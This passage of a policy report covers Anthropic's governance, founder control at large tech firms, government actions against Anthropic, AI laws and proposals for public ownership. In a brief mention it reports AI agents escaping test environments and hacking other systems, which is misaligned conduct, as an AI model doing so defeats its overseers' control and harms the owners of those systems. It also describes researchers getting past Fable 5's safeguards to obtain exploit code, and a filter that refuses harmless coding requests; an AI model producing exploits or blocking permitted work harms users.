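The trustees also depend on Anthropic for much of what they know. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust's original design as the company's lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees can request any information they reasonably need, but that Anthropic may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets. The charter in force before the share sale also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That is better than what OpenAI's directors had in 2023, when they complained that Altman was not telling them enough. But the trust has no role in daily management or strategy, so it influences the company mainly through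 the directors it picks.

The trust has not always used even that power promptly. A director it had elected resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left six directors, only three of whom the trust had elected. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei could break most tied votes, except when he had a conflict of interest, such as in a vote on his own dismissal. But a 3–3 vote on dismissing him would have left him in his job anyway.

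### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a failsafe that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way out if it went badly.

Fried considers this "kill switch" the best part of the design because trustees who know that investors can remove them will probably back down before a fight escalates. But he gave that opinion in June 2026, before Anthropic sold shares to the public and gave its founders a majority of the general vote. If the founders' majority counts in a vote to override the trust, outside investors can't reach even half of the votes without them.

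The founders have a more promising route through the employees, as Mowshowitz noticed in the October filing. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits and allow votes only on certain matters. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as providing tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

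Fried imagined investors using the kill switch to restrain trustees who cared too little about money. But founders and employees control it, so the people the trust is supposed to check can end its oversight. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to quit to get their chief executive back, whereas Anthropic's could help reinstate theirs by voting. Employees might side with the trust if a founder did something reckless, since many joined Anthropic because of its concern about safety, but they also own shares.

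A limited liability company owned by all seven founders holds the Class F share. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote it, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg explains. So four founders acting together could apparently vote Amodei off the board. The share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven belong to that company.

After that, the directors would serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Staggered terms are an old defense against hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win at least two elections to replace most of a board. At Anthropic, even winning two elections would not give a buyer a majority if the trust still elected four of the seven directors.

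### How founders outvote everyone else

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no trust or foundation above their founders, who keep control mainly through supervoting shares. Alphabet also has a large class of shares with no votes, which lets its founders keep control with an even smaller stake.

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each usually needs about 9.1% of a company's shares for a majority of the votes. If half of the company's shares carry no vote, the founder needs only about 4.5%. In 2025 Alphabet had about 12.1 billion shares, of which 5.8 billion had one vote each, 850 million had ten and the rest had none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held about 750 million of the ten-vote shares, which gave them a majority, with 7.5 billion of 14.3 billion votes.

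| Controllers | Approximate share of the equity | Approximate share of the votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | 13.5% | 61% |
| Page and Brin at Alphabet | 6% | 52% |
| Musk at SpaceX, before its share sale | At least 36% | 85% |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 9% | 57%, for three of seven board seats |

Musk's minimum stake assumes that he held only ten-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares. If other people held ten-vote shares too, he must have owned more. The Anthropic figure adds the votes from the founders' ordinary shares to the 50.1% of the vote they get from their special share. Those ordinary shares carry a larger portion of the vote than they otherwise would because Amazon, Google and the company's public-benefit fund hold about a third of Anthropic without voting rights.

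Meta's other shareholders together hold only 39% of the votes, so they cannot outvote Zuckerberg. In 2019 investors proposed replacing him as chair of the board while keeping him as chief executive. Outside shareholders cast about two-thirds of their votes for the proposal, but it failed. In theory the board could dismiss him, but he could then elect a new board that would hire him back. Musk is in the same position at SpaceX.

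Alphabet is a little different because neither founder is chief executive. Page and Brin each have roughly a quarter of the votes, so together they could replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Other shareholders could decide the matter only if the founders disagreed.

### What shareholders can sue for

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can still go to court. They can sue on the company's behalf when its directors or controller have harmed it, and any money recovered normally goes to the company. They can also sue for themselves if a controller treats them unfairly or the company misleads them about its shares. These suits have cost founders money and stopped some of their plans, but none has removed a founder from any of the five companies.

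The most successful lawsuits concerned voting rights. In 2012, Google planned to issue non-voting shares so that Page and Brin could keep control while the company grew. Shareholders sued, and Google agreed to compensate owners of the new shares if those shares traded for much less than the old ones. It issued the shares and later paid about $522 million in compensation. Facebook proposed a similar plan in 2016 so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his shares without losing control. He dropped it the following year, days before he was due to testify in a lawsuit over the plan.

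Suits over how founders run their companies have achieved less. Facebook shareholders sought more than $8 billion from Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders over privacy violations that led to large fines. The defendants settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial. At Tesla, which Musk also runs, a shareholder with nine shares challenged Musk's pay package, worth about $56 billion. A Delaware judge canceled it in 2024 because Musk had too much influence over the directors who approved it. The state's supreme court restored it in December 2025.

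A Delaware law of March 2025 made it harder to sue a controller who does business with their own company. For example, if Zuckerberg owned a robotics startup and wanted Meta to buy it, he would normally have had to prove in court that the deal was fair under the old rules, unless both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. Now either approval can protect him. He would still need both to buy out all of Meta's other shareholders.

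The law also makes courts more willing to presume that directors of listed companies are independent, and it limits the internal documents that shareholders can demand before they sue. Supporters say it gives companies clearer rules and discourages suits that mostly enrich lawyers. The committee must still have no personal interest in the deal. But Zuckerberg's votes elect its members, and the shareholders' vote, which he couldn't influence in that way, is now optional. The change matters most for Meta and Alphabet, whose controllers also own or fund other ventures.

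SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Texas law applies instead. Since 2025, Texas has let public companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf. At the share price when Musk made his latest pledge to children's accounts, 3% of SpaceX would be worth about $52 billion, far more than the stake of the man with nine Tesla shares.

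Courts and regulators can sometimes remove a leader whom shareholders can't. In narrow circumstances, a Delaware court can remove a director who has committed a felony or been disloyal to the company. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, sued Musk for tweeting that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. It asked a court to bar him from leading any public company. He settled by paying $20 million and stepping down as Tesla's chair for at least three years, but remained chief executive.

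### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

Only shareholders can sue the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI for neglecting the public purpose. Anthropic set up its trust partly to fill this gap. Under Delaware law, shareholders who sue a public benefit corporation over how it balances profit and purpose must together own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. Anthropic is listed, so anyone with about 24,000 shares, at the November offering price, could bring such a suit. At OpenAI, which is not listed, shareholders would together need about $25 billion in shares. Apart from the Foundation, only a few very large investors own that much, and they have little reason to sue for changes that would lower profits.

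The plaintiffs would probably lose anyway. A director with no conflict of interest satisfies the law by making an informed decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Suppose Anthropic's board released a model early because a competitor was about to overtake the company. The directors could argue that staying at the frontier serves the mission, and a judge would struggle to call that irrational.

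Anthropic's trustees must use their powers to serve the trust's own purpose. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic could enforce the trust's terms, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Here too, a member of the public who thought the trustees were neglecting humanity's interests would have no legal claim.

A company can also give up its public purpose. Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped that status by May 2024. He controlled xAI, so nobody inside the company could stop him. The change attracted almost no public attention until August 2025, and during much of that time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission.

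Anthropic's founders would have a harder time. Under Delaware's default rules, the board must propose the change before shareholders vote on it. The founders' share would be enough to win an ordinary majority vote, but they would first need support from the trust's directors, or the employees' help in overruling the trust.

### Why founders and some investors defend this

Defenders of founder control argue that investors are often too impatient. When Google went public in 2004, Page and Brin told investors that the company would accept lower short-term profits for projects that might pay off years later, and that having two classes of shares would help it do so. In 2006 Zuckerberg turned down Yahoo's offer to buy Facebook for about $1 billion, although several people around him wanted to sell. Facebook was later worth more than $1 trillion.

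Share prices give some support to the case for founder control. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that since 1980, technology companies that went public with two classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, as Lichtenberg reports. That doesn't show that founder control caused the better returns. A founder can insist on extra votes only if investors badly want to buy, so the companies with two classes may have been more promising from the start. Three years is also too short to learn what happens when a founder stays in charge for decades.

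Safety is an additional argument for founder control at AI companies. A company that delays a dangerous model loses sales, and investors could replace directors who kept doing that. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by KSL, describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." If they are right about the risks and willing to lose money over them, their votes protect everyone else. But founders have the same voting power when they are wrong. Zuckerberg could use his to release a dangerous model against investors' wishes, just as Amodei could use his to hold one back.

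Founder control can help or hurt efforts to share the gains. A founder with a secure majority can support a large gift to the public without fearing that investors will vote in a new board, though investors might still sue. But the same founder can also refuse every request, and it could be a long time before a more generous successor takes over. Many institutional investors want supervoting shares to expire within seven years of a company going public unless the other shareholders vote to keep them. Anthropic's founders' share will last until most of them have left. Meta's ten-vote shares have no expiration date, so Zuckerberg, who is 42, could keep control for decades.

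## What governments have made AI companies do so far

A government can overrule a company's founder without removing him. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department and began shutting off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide the same day. A founder with full voting control could not have prevented this. Neither that order nor any other government action against a frontier AI company has yet given the public a share of the company's earnings beyond ordinary taxes.

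### The "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic's first fight with the Trump administration was over how the military could use its Claude models. In July 2025 the company won a two-year Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the department asked it to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

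On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

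Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

The Defense Department based the label on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. She found in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect,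 leaving only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin left the department free to buy its AI from someone else.

The other case went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the judges refused to suspend the label, because they did not want to manage the military's AI suppliers during an armed conflict. In September they upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work.

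On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

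The label did not make Anthropic give in, and the government collected nothing from the company. The contract was worth no more than $100 million a year on average, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The greater danger was that other customers would leave. More than 100 business customers asked about the label, and Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Lin's early order prevented much of that loss, and the company's sales kept growing quickly.

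### How the government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The June order worked much faster. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against such use and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defense against hackers.

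The Commerce Department's letter required a license before any foreign national, even one in the United States or employed by Anthropic, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. It complied at once, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Anthropic said it supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

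A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's shareholders, prompted the letter. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software weaknesses. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including some of its competitors', and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every one could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if its results are right, taking Fable 5 offline removed very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

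The department's legal authority was also uncertain. It relied on a 2018 law that lets it control exports of new technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence agencies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises several doubts:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
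- In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the position that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
- The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On June 26 the department let a group of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, before any court had ruled on whether the order was legal.

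Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless coding requests. It agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on safety procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

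Anthropic also promised government partners a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. This is the closest the dispute came to producing a payment, since computing power costs money. But the company will provide it for work on AI security, not for the public to use or sell.

### Voluntary testing and the delay of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that lets companies volunteer their most capable models for government testing before release. The government gets up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a license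 or approval for AI models.

OpenAI soon showed that a voluntary system can delay a model's general release. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request and did not think such a process should become "the long-term default." It scheduled the general release for July 9, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

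No law required the delay of roughly two weeks, so OpenAI had no order to challenge in court. It could have refused the request, but that would have been hard because the agency making it had just shut down a product of OpenAI's main competitor. OpenAI was also discussing a gift of 5% of its shares with the same administration that summer. Nothing public shows that officials linked the gift to the delay, and OpenAI may also have wanted the extra time for testing.

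The government finished the details of its testing system in August but had not published them when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. That makes it hard for outsiders to check whether officials treat all the companies alike.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls, but it is only "morally binding," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitment itself provides no way to penalize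 companies that miss those dates.

### Fines under the EU AI Act and state laws

Europe and some American states have passed laws with actual penalties.

| Law | Main duties for developers of the most capable models | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Test models for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, protect models from theft, and publish a summary of the training data | 3% of worldwide sales in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher |
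| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

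The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The company can respond before the Commission decides, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

Suppose Anthropic's sales reach €45 billion in 2026. A fine imposed in 2027 could then be as high as 3% of that, or €1.35 billion. A smaller company with sales of €200 million could owe €15 million, because 3% of its sales would be only €6 million. The calculation uses the previous year's sales, so a fast-growing company faces a much lower maximum fine if the Commission acts early. A fine imposed on Anthropic this December would be based on its 2025 sales, which were far lower.

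The Commission had not fined any frontier AI company under these rules by early December. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the first dispute may be over whether the Commission has authority in these cases.

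The American state fines are much smaller. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, enough to pay California's maximum fine for one violation about every eight minutes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are better understood as disclosure laws that give officials and the public information about what the companies are doing. A company that published a false safety plan would risk more from the scandal than from the fine. Neither law requires companies to get a state's approval before releasing a model.

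### Whether executives are personally liable

The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their fines on the company that develops the model. None sets a separate fine or prison sentence for a chief executive whose company breaks the rules. Executives can still face personal penalties under older laws, such as those against fraud. Musk, for example, paid $20 million under securities law over his tweets about Tesla.

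A founder bears part of a company's fine through their shares, but the amount is small. Amodei owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, so he would bear about $21 million of a $1.5 billion fine, out of a stake worth about $20 billion. He would bear about $14,000 of a $1 million state fine. The direct cost to the people who run AI companies is close to nothing, though these laws may worry them because an investigation is embarrassing and takes up time.

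### Anthropic's settlement with authors

The largest sum a frontier AI company has paid under legal pressure over how it built its models went to copyright owners. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, so Anthropic did not need permission for it. But he also ruled that fair use did not cover downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library.

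Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which put Anthropic at enormous risk. American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, depending on how serious the violation is, even if the owner can't prove a loss. The final list had about 482,000 works. The range of possible damages was therefore:

482,000 × $750 = about $360 million

482,000 × $150,000 = about $72 billion

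Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. The per-work amount is four times the legal minimum and about 2% of the maximum. Authors and publishers share the payment for many of the books. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. It was to pay the settlement over about two years, with the first $300 million due within days of Alsup's preliminary approval in September 2025.

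The authors got money because Congress had already set damages for each violation and because the books could be counted. People who lose work to AI have neither advantage. The settlement gives authors no claim on Anthropic's future earnings, and it was only about 0.1% of investors' valuation of the company in November 2026. If other courts agree with Alsup about training, a company that buys its books can avoid this kind of payment.

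### How AI companies push back

AI companies also lobby to change the rules before governments can use them. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, which covered all its political interests, not only AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. These amounts are tiny for companies of this size, and the laws at stake could cost them far more.

California's SB 53 followed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. SB 1047 would have required outside audits. If a violation caused serious harm, it would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

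New York's law also became weaker before the governor signed it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the industry lobbied for changes, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only if the maximum fines were cut to a tenth of those amounts. Lobbying may not fully explain these changes, since both governors also worried about driving a valuable industry out of their states.

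The companies and their leaders have spent much larger sums on elections, though not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safety rules. Meta set up its own political committees for state elections.

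It is hard to tell how many votes such money changes, because these groups often support candidates who would have won anyway. The clearest result on sharing wealth is the defeat of California's billionaire tax. The tax's opponents spent almost 19 times as much as Anthropic gave to Public First Action.

### Stopping a product and sharing its earnings

Governments find it easier to stop an AI product than to take part of its earnings, partly because Congress has given agencies broad powers over exports and military purchases. No comparable law lets an agency claim a company's profits or shares. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, as the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic's label shows.

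How long a measure must last matters just as much. An order to stop a product can achieve its purpose within weeks, even if a court would eventually have struck it down. Anthropic had changed Fable 5's safeguards and made its promises before the lawsuit over the export controls had progressed. A claim on earnings has to last for decades to be worth much, so it must survive court challenges and changes of government.

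Stopping a product also produces no gains to share. If a model earns a company $10 million a day in taxable profit, an 18-day shutdown costs the company $180 million and the US Treasury about $38 million in corporate tax. Customers lose access to the model too.

A government could still threaten a shutdown to bargain for a stake. But 5% of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion at its November offering price, equal to about 13 months of sales at its third-quarter rate. A shutdown of a few weeks would therefore be a weak threat unless investors expected it to drive customers away for good. Suppose they thought a long shutdown would destroy 20% of Anthropic's value. Giving up 5% to prevent it would make sense only if the chance of a shutdown was above one in four and the government could credibly promise not to repeat the threat.

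Such a promise would be hard to believe from an administration that kept the right to reimpose its controls. A company might also sue, and the government would have a weak constitutional case for demanding shares in return for permission to release a model. Lin's ruling adds another risk for the government, because officials who punish a company for speaking out may lose in court even when they cite national security.

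Frontier AI companies have so far made only small concessions to governments: early access to models, information, some computing power and a short delay. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on military use even when the president ordered every agency to stop using its products. Losing half of the company's equity, or even a twentieth, would cost its owners far more than anything the government has asked for so far, so they would have a much stronger reason to fight such a demand.

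## Whether a government can be both owner and regulator

A government that acquired shares in AI companies would still have to regulate them. It might have to investigate a company whose board included directors it had appointed. Supporters think public ownership would give the public influence it now lacks. Critics expect the government to protect the companies it owns, or to use its shareholder votes against political opponents.

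In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, treat the dispute as one about democracy, asking whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They criticize the Trump administration for buying stakes with almost no public discussion but want to keep public ownership. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who also favor public ownership, call voluntary stakes "another form of corruption" because a company can offer shares in return for weaker regulation.

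The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang warns that a government with a stake "may think twice before intervening aggressively against the company," according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. The American Action Forum fears too much interference, and thinks that even directors the government did not choose might vote its way to avoid retribution.

Anthropic's fight with the Defense Department suggests how that could happen. If Sanders's fund had existed in February 2026, an administration that controlled it could have tried to elect directors willing to drop the company's two restrictions on military use. Judge Lin ruled against the government partly because it had punished Anthropic for public criticism. A shareholder vote with a plausible business reason would have been harder to challenge.

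### What a safety rule would cost the government

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a new rule on safety testing would cut its value by 10%, or $100 billion. The government would lose $5 billion on its shares if it owned 5% of the company, or $50 billion if it owned 50%. It would also lose about $27 billion in tax revenue, because at a 21% tax rate, the present value of profits before tax must fall by about $127 billion for shareholders to lose $100 billion.

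| Government's stake | Loss on its shares | Loss of future corporate tax | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $27 billion | $27 billion |
| 5% | $5 billion | $27 billion | $32 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | $27 billion | $77 billion |

A 5% stake adds less than a fifth to the financial interest that the government already has. A 50% stake almost triples it.

Yearly payments to citizens would make the loss more visible. If an industry-wide rule cut the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 10%, a payment of $1,030 would fall by $103. Voters would notice the smaller payment but not the accident that the rule prevented. With a 5% stake in OpenAI, the same 10% drop would reduce the payment from about $9 to about $8, and few people would care.

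A government that took the public's safety seriously could still adopt the rule. If the rule had a one-in-ten chance of preventing $2 trillion in damage, its expected benefit would be $200 billion, twice the cost to shareholders. Ownership affects the decision when officials worry more about the next payment than about an unlikely disaster. Supporters can also argue that a half-owner could order the testing from inside the company and stop it from lobbying against the rule.

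### General Motors, Volkswagen and Intel

The US government became the majority owner of General Motors in 2009. It put about $50 billion into the failing carmaker and received roughly 61% of the company that emerged from bankruptcy. By the time it sold its last shares in December 2013, it had recovered about $39 billion. The rescue was meant to keep the car industry from collapsing during a recession, so the loss of about $11 billion doesn't make it a failure.

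President Obama's administration promised to stay out of GM's daily management and to vote only on major matters, such as the choice of directors. It largely kept this promise, but members of Congress pressured the company. Representative Barney Frank, for example, persuaded GM to delay closing a parts warehouse in his home state of Massachusetts.

The clearest conflict of interest was over tax. American law limits how much a company can use old losses to reduce its taxes after a large change in ownership. The Treasury announced that this limit would not apply to changes caused by its rescue investments. GM had about $45 billion in old losses, which could save it up to $16 billion at the 35% tax rate of the time. The law professor Mark Ramseyer and the economist Eric Rasmusen objected that the Treasury had exempted its own company from the limit, which raised the price of the shares it planned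 to sell.

The evidence on safety is less clear. GM sold cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, and the company eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Federal regulators decided against a formal investigation in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, and again in 2010, when it was the company's largest shareholder. They may simply have missed the problem both times.

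Volkswagen, one of Wilkins and Tucker's examples, shows that a public owner can influence a company and still fail to prevent wrongdoing. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, and two seats on the board that supervises the managers. It has used this influence to defend jobs at German factories. But its directors did not stop Volkswagen from installing software that cheated emissions tests in about 11 million diesel cars. American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. The state's premier, who sat on the board, then let the company check a draft of his speech about the fraud to parliament. He said he wanted to get the facts right.

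The government's Intel stake, though very profitable so far, is too recent to show much about conflicts of interest. Because the government must usually vote with Intel's board, it has had little opportunity to misuse its votes. But Lutnick promoted Intel's chips to other technology leaders, which didn't require votes. His department holds the stake and also decides which chips Intel's competitors may export.

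### China's 1% stakes

The Chinese government has shown that an owner can have a lot of influence with very few shares. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. This "special management share" came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and the investor chose an official from the internet regulator. State investors have taken similar stakes in other technology companies, including the social network Weibo, to influence what they publish.

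The danger of a 1% stake is that the government will use its board seat to censor. The stake brings in too little money to make a regulator lenient. China's government already has enormous power over companies, so the shares may matter less there than they would in the United States. But the ByteDance stake is still a warning about plans that limit only the size of a government's holding, because a 1% stake with a veto can give officials more control than a 10% stake without one.

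### Norway's and Alaska's funds

Norway avoids most of the conflict by investing its oil fund entirely abroad, so the fund owns no companies that depend mainly on Norwegian regulators. The fund manages more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). It also spreads the money across thousands of companies. If it held 1.5% of the $1 trillion company in the earlier example, the safety rule would cost it $1.5 billion, less than 0.1% of the fund's value.

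The fund follows ethical rules approved by parliament, which exclude tobacco producers, makers of certain weapons and companies involved in serious human rights abuses. An independent council recommends exclusions, and Norway's central bank makes the final decision. Money has still affected the rules. In November 2025 parliament suspended new ethical exclusions pending a review, after the government warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies over their work for Israel.

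A closer comparison for Bearer-Friend and Polcz is American public pension funds, which hold about $5.3 trillion and invest part of it in companies that state governments also tax and regulate. Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that many of these funds earn less than private funds because they have several goals, but accept this because they want influence as well as money. A fund that owned half of every large AI company would have far more influence than a pension fund with small stakes in thousands of companies, and far more to lose from a single law.

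Alaska's fund is best known for its yearly dividend. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had resembled it before the payments began in 1982. They found no effect on total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that people spent the money locally, which created jobs and made up for any reduction in work. The result suggests that a payment of about $1,000 would not lead many people to quit, but it is much weaker evidence about a basic income large enough to live on.

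The size of the dividend has caused political conflict for a decade. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half, to $1,022, because low oil prices had left the state with a large budget deficit. Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature decides the payment each year, subject to the governor's veto. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising much larger dividends. The payment reached $3,284 in 2022 and was down to $1,000 by 2025, according to the U.S. Senate bill.

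Alaska now takes up to 5% of its Permanent Fund's average value each year, the same rate Sanders proposes. That is roughly $4 billion from a fund of about $89 billion. Paying $1,000 to about 600,000 people uses only about $600 million, and most of the rest pays for state government. Sanders's bill also leaves the payment to yearly appropriations, so Congress would probably have the same fight over how to divide the money.

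### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an independent fund

Sanders's bill would let the president dismiss the fund's commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Eleven days after he introduced it, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress could not use the same wording to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The justices held, six to three, that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will. They overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such protections.

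The ruling doesn't automatically cover an AI fund, because Chief Justice Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power. He relied on the fact that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues in the government's name. Sanders's commission would do none of these things. Its defenders could argue that it would vote its shares as any investor does, and that Roberts accepted that some bodies created by Congress, such as the Boy Scouts, have no executive power.

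That argument would probably fail. The Court also said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The commission would use half the votes at private companies to pursue goals set by Congress, and its directors would have a legal immunity that ordinary investors' directors lack. A court could strike down the protection from dismissal and leave the rest of the law in place. The president would then have great influence over half the votes at every large AI company.

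Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whose governors are still protected. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day, the Court voted five to four against letting Trump remove a Fed governor while her case continued. The majority held that the Fed belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). But Congress couldn't simply give the AI shares to the Fed. The Court barred Congress from giving the Fed new regulatory powers only remotely connected to monetary policy, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

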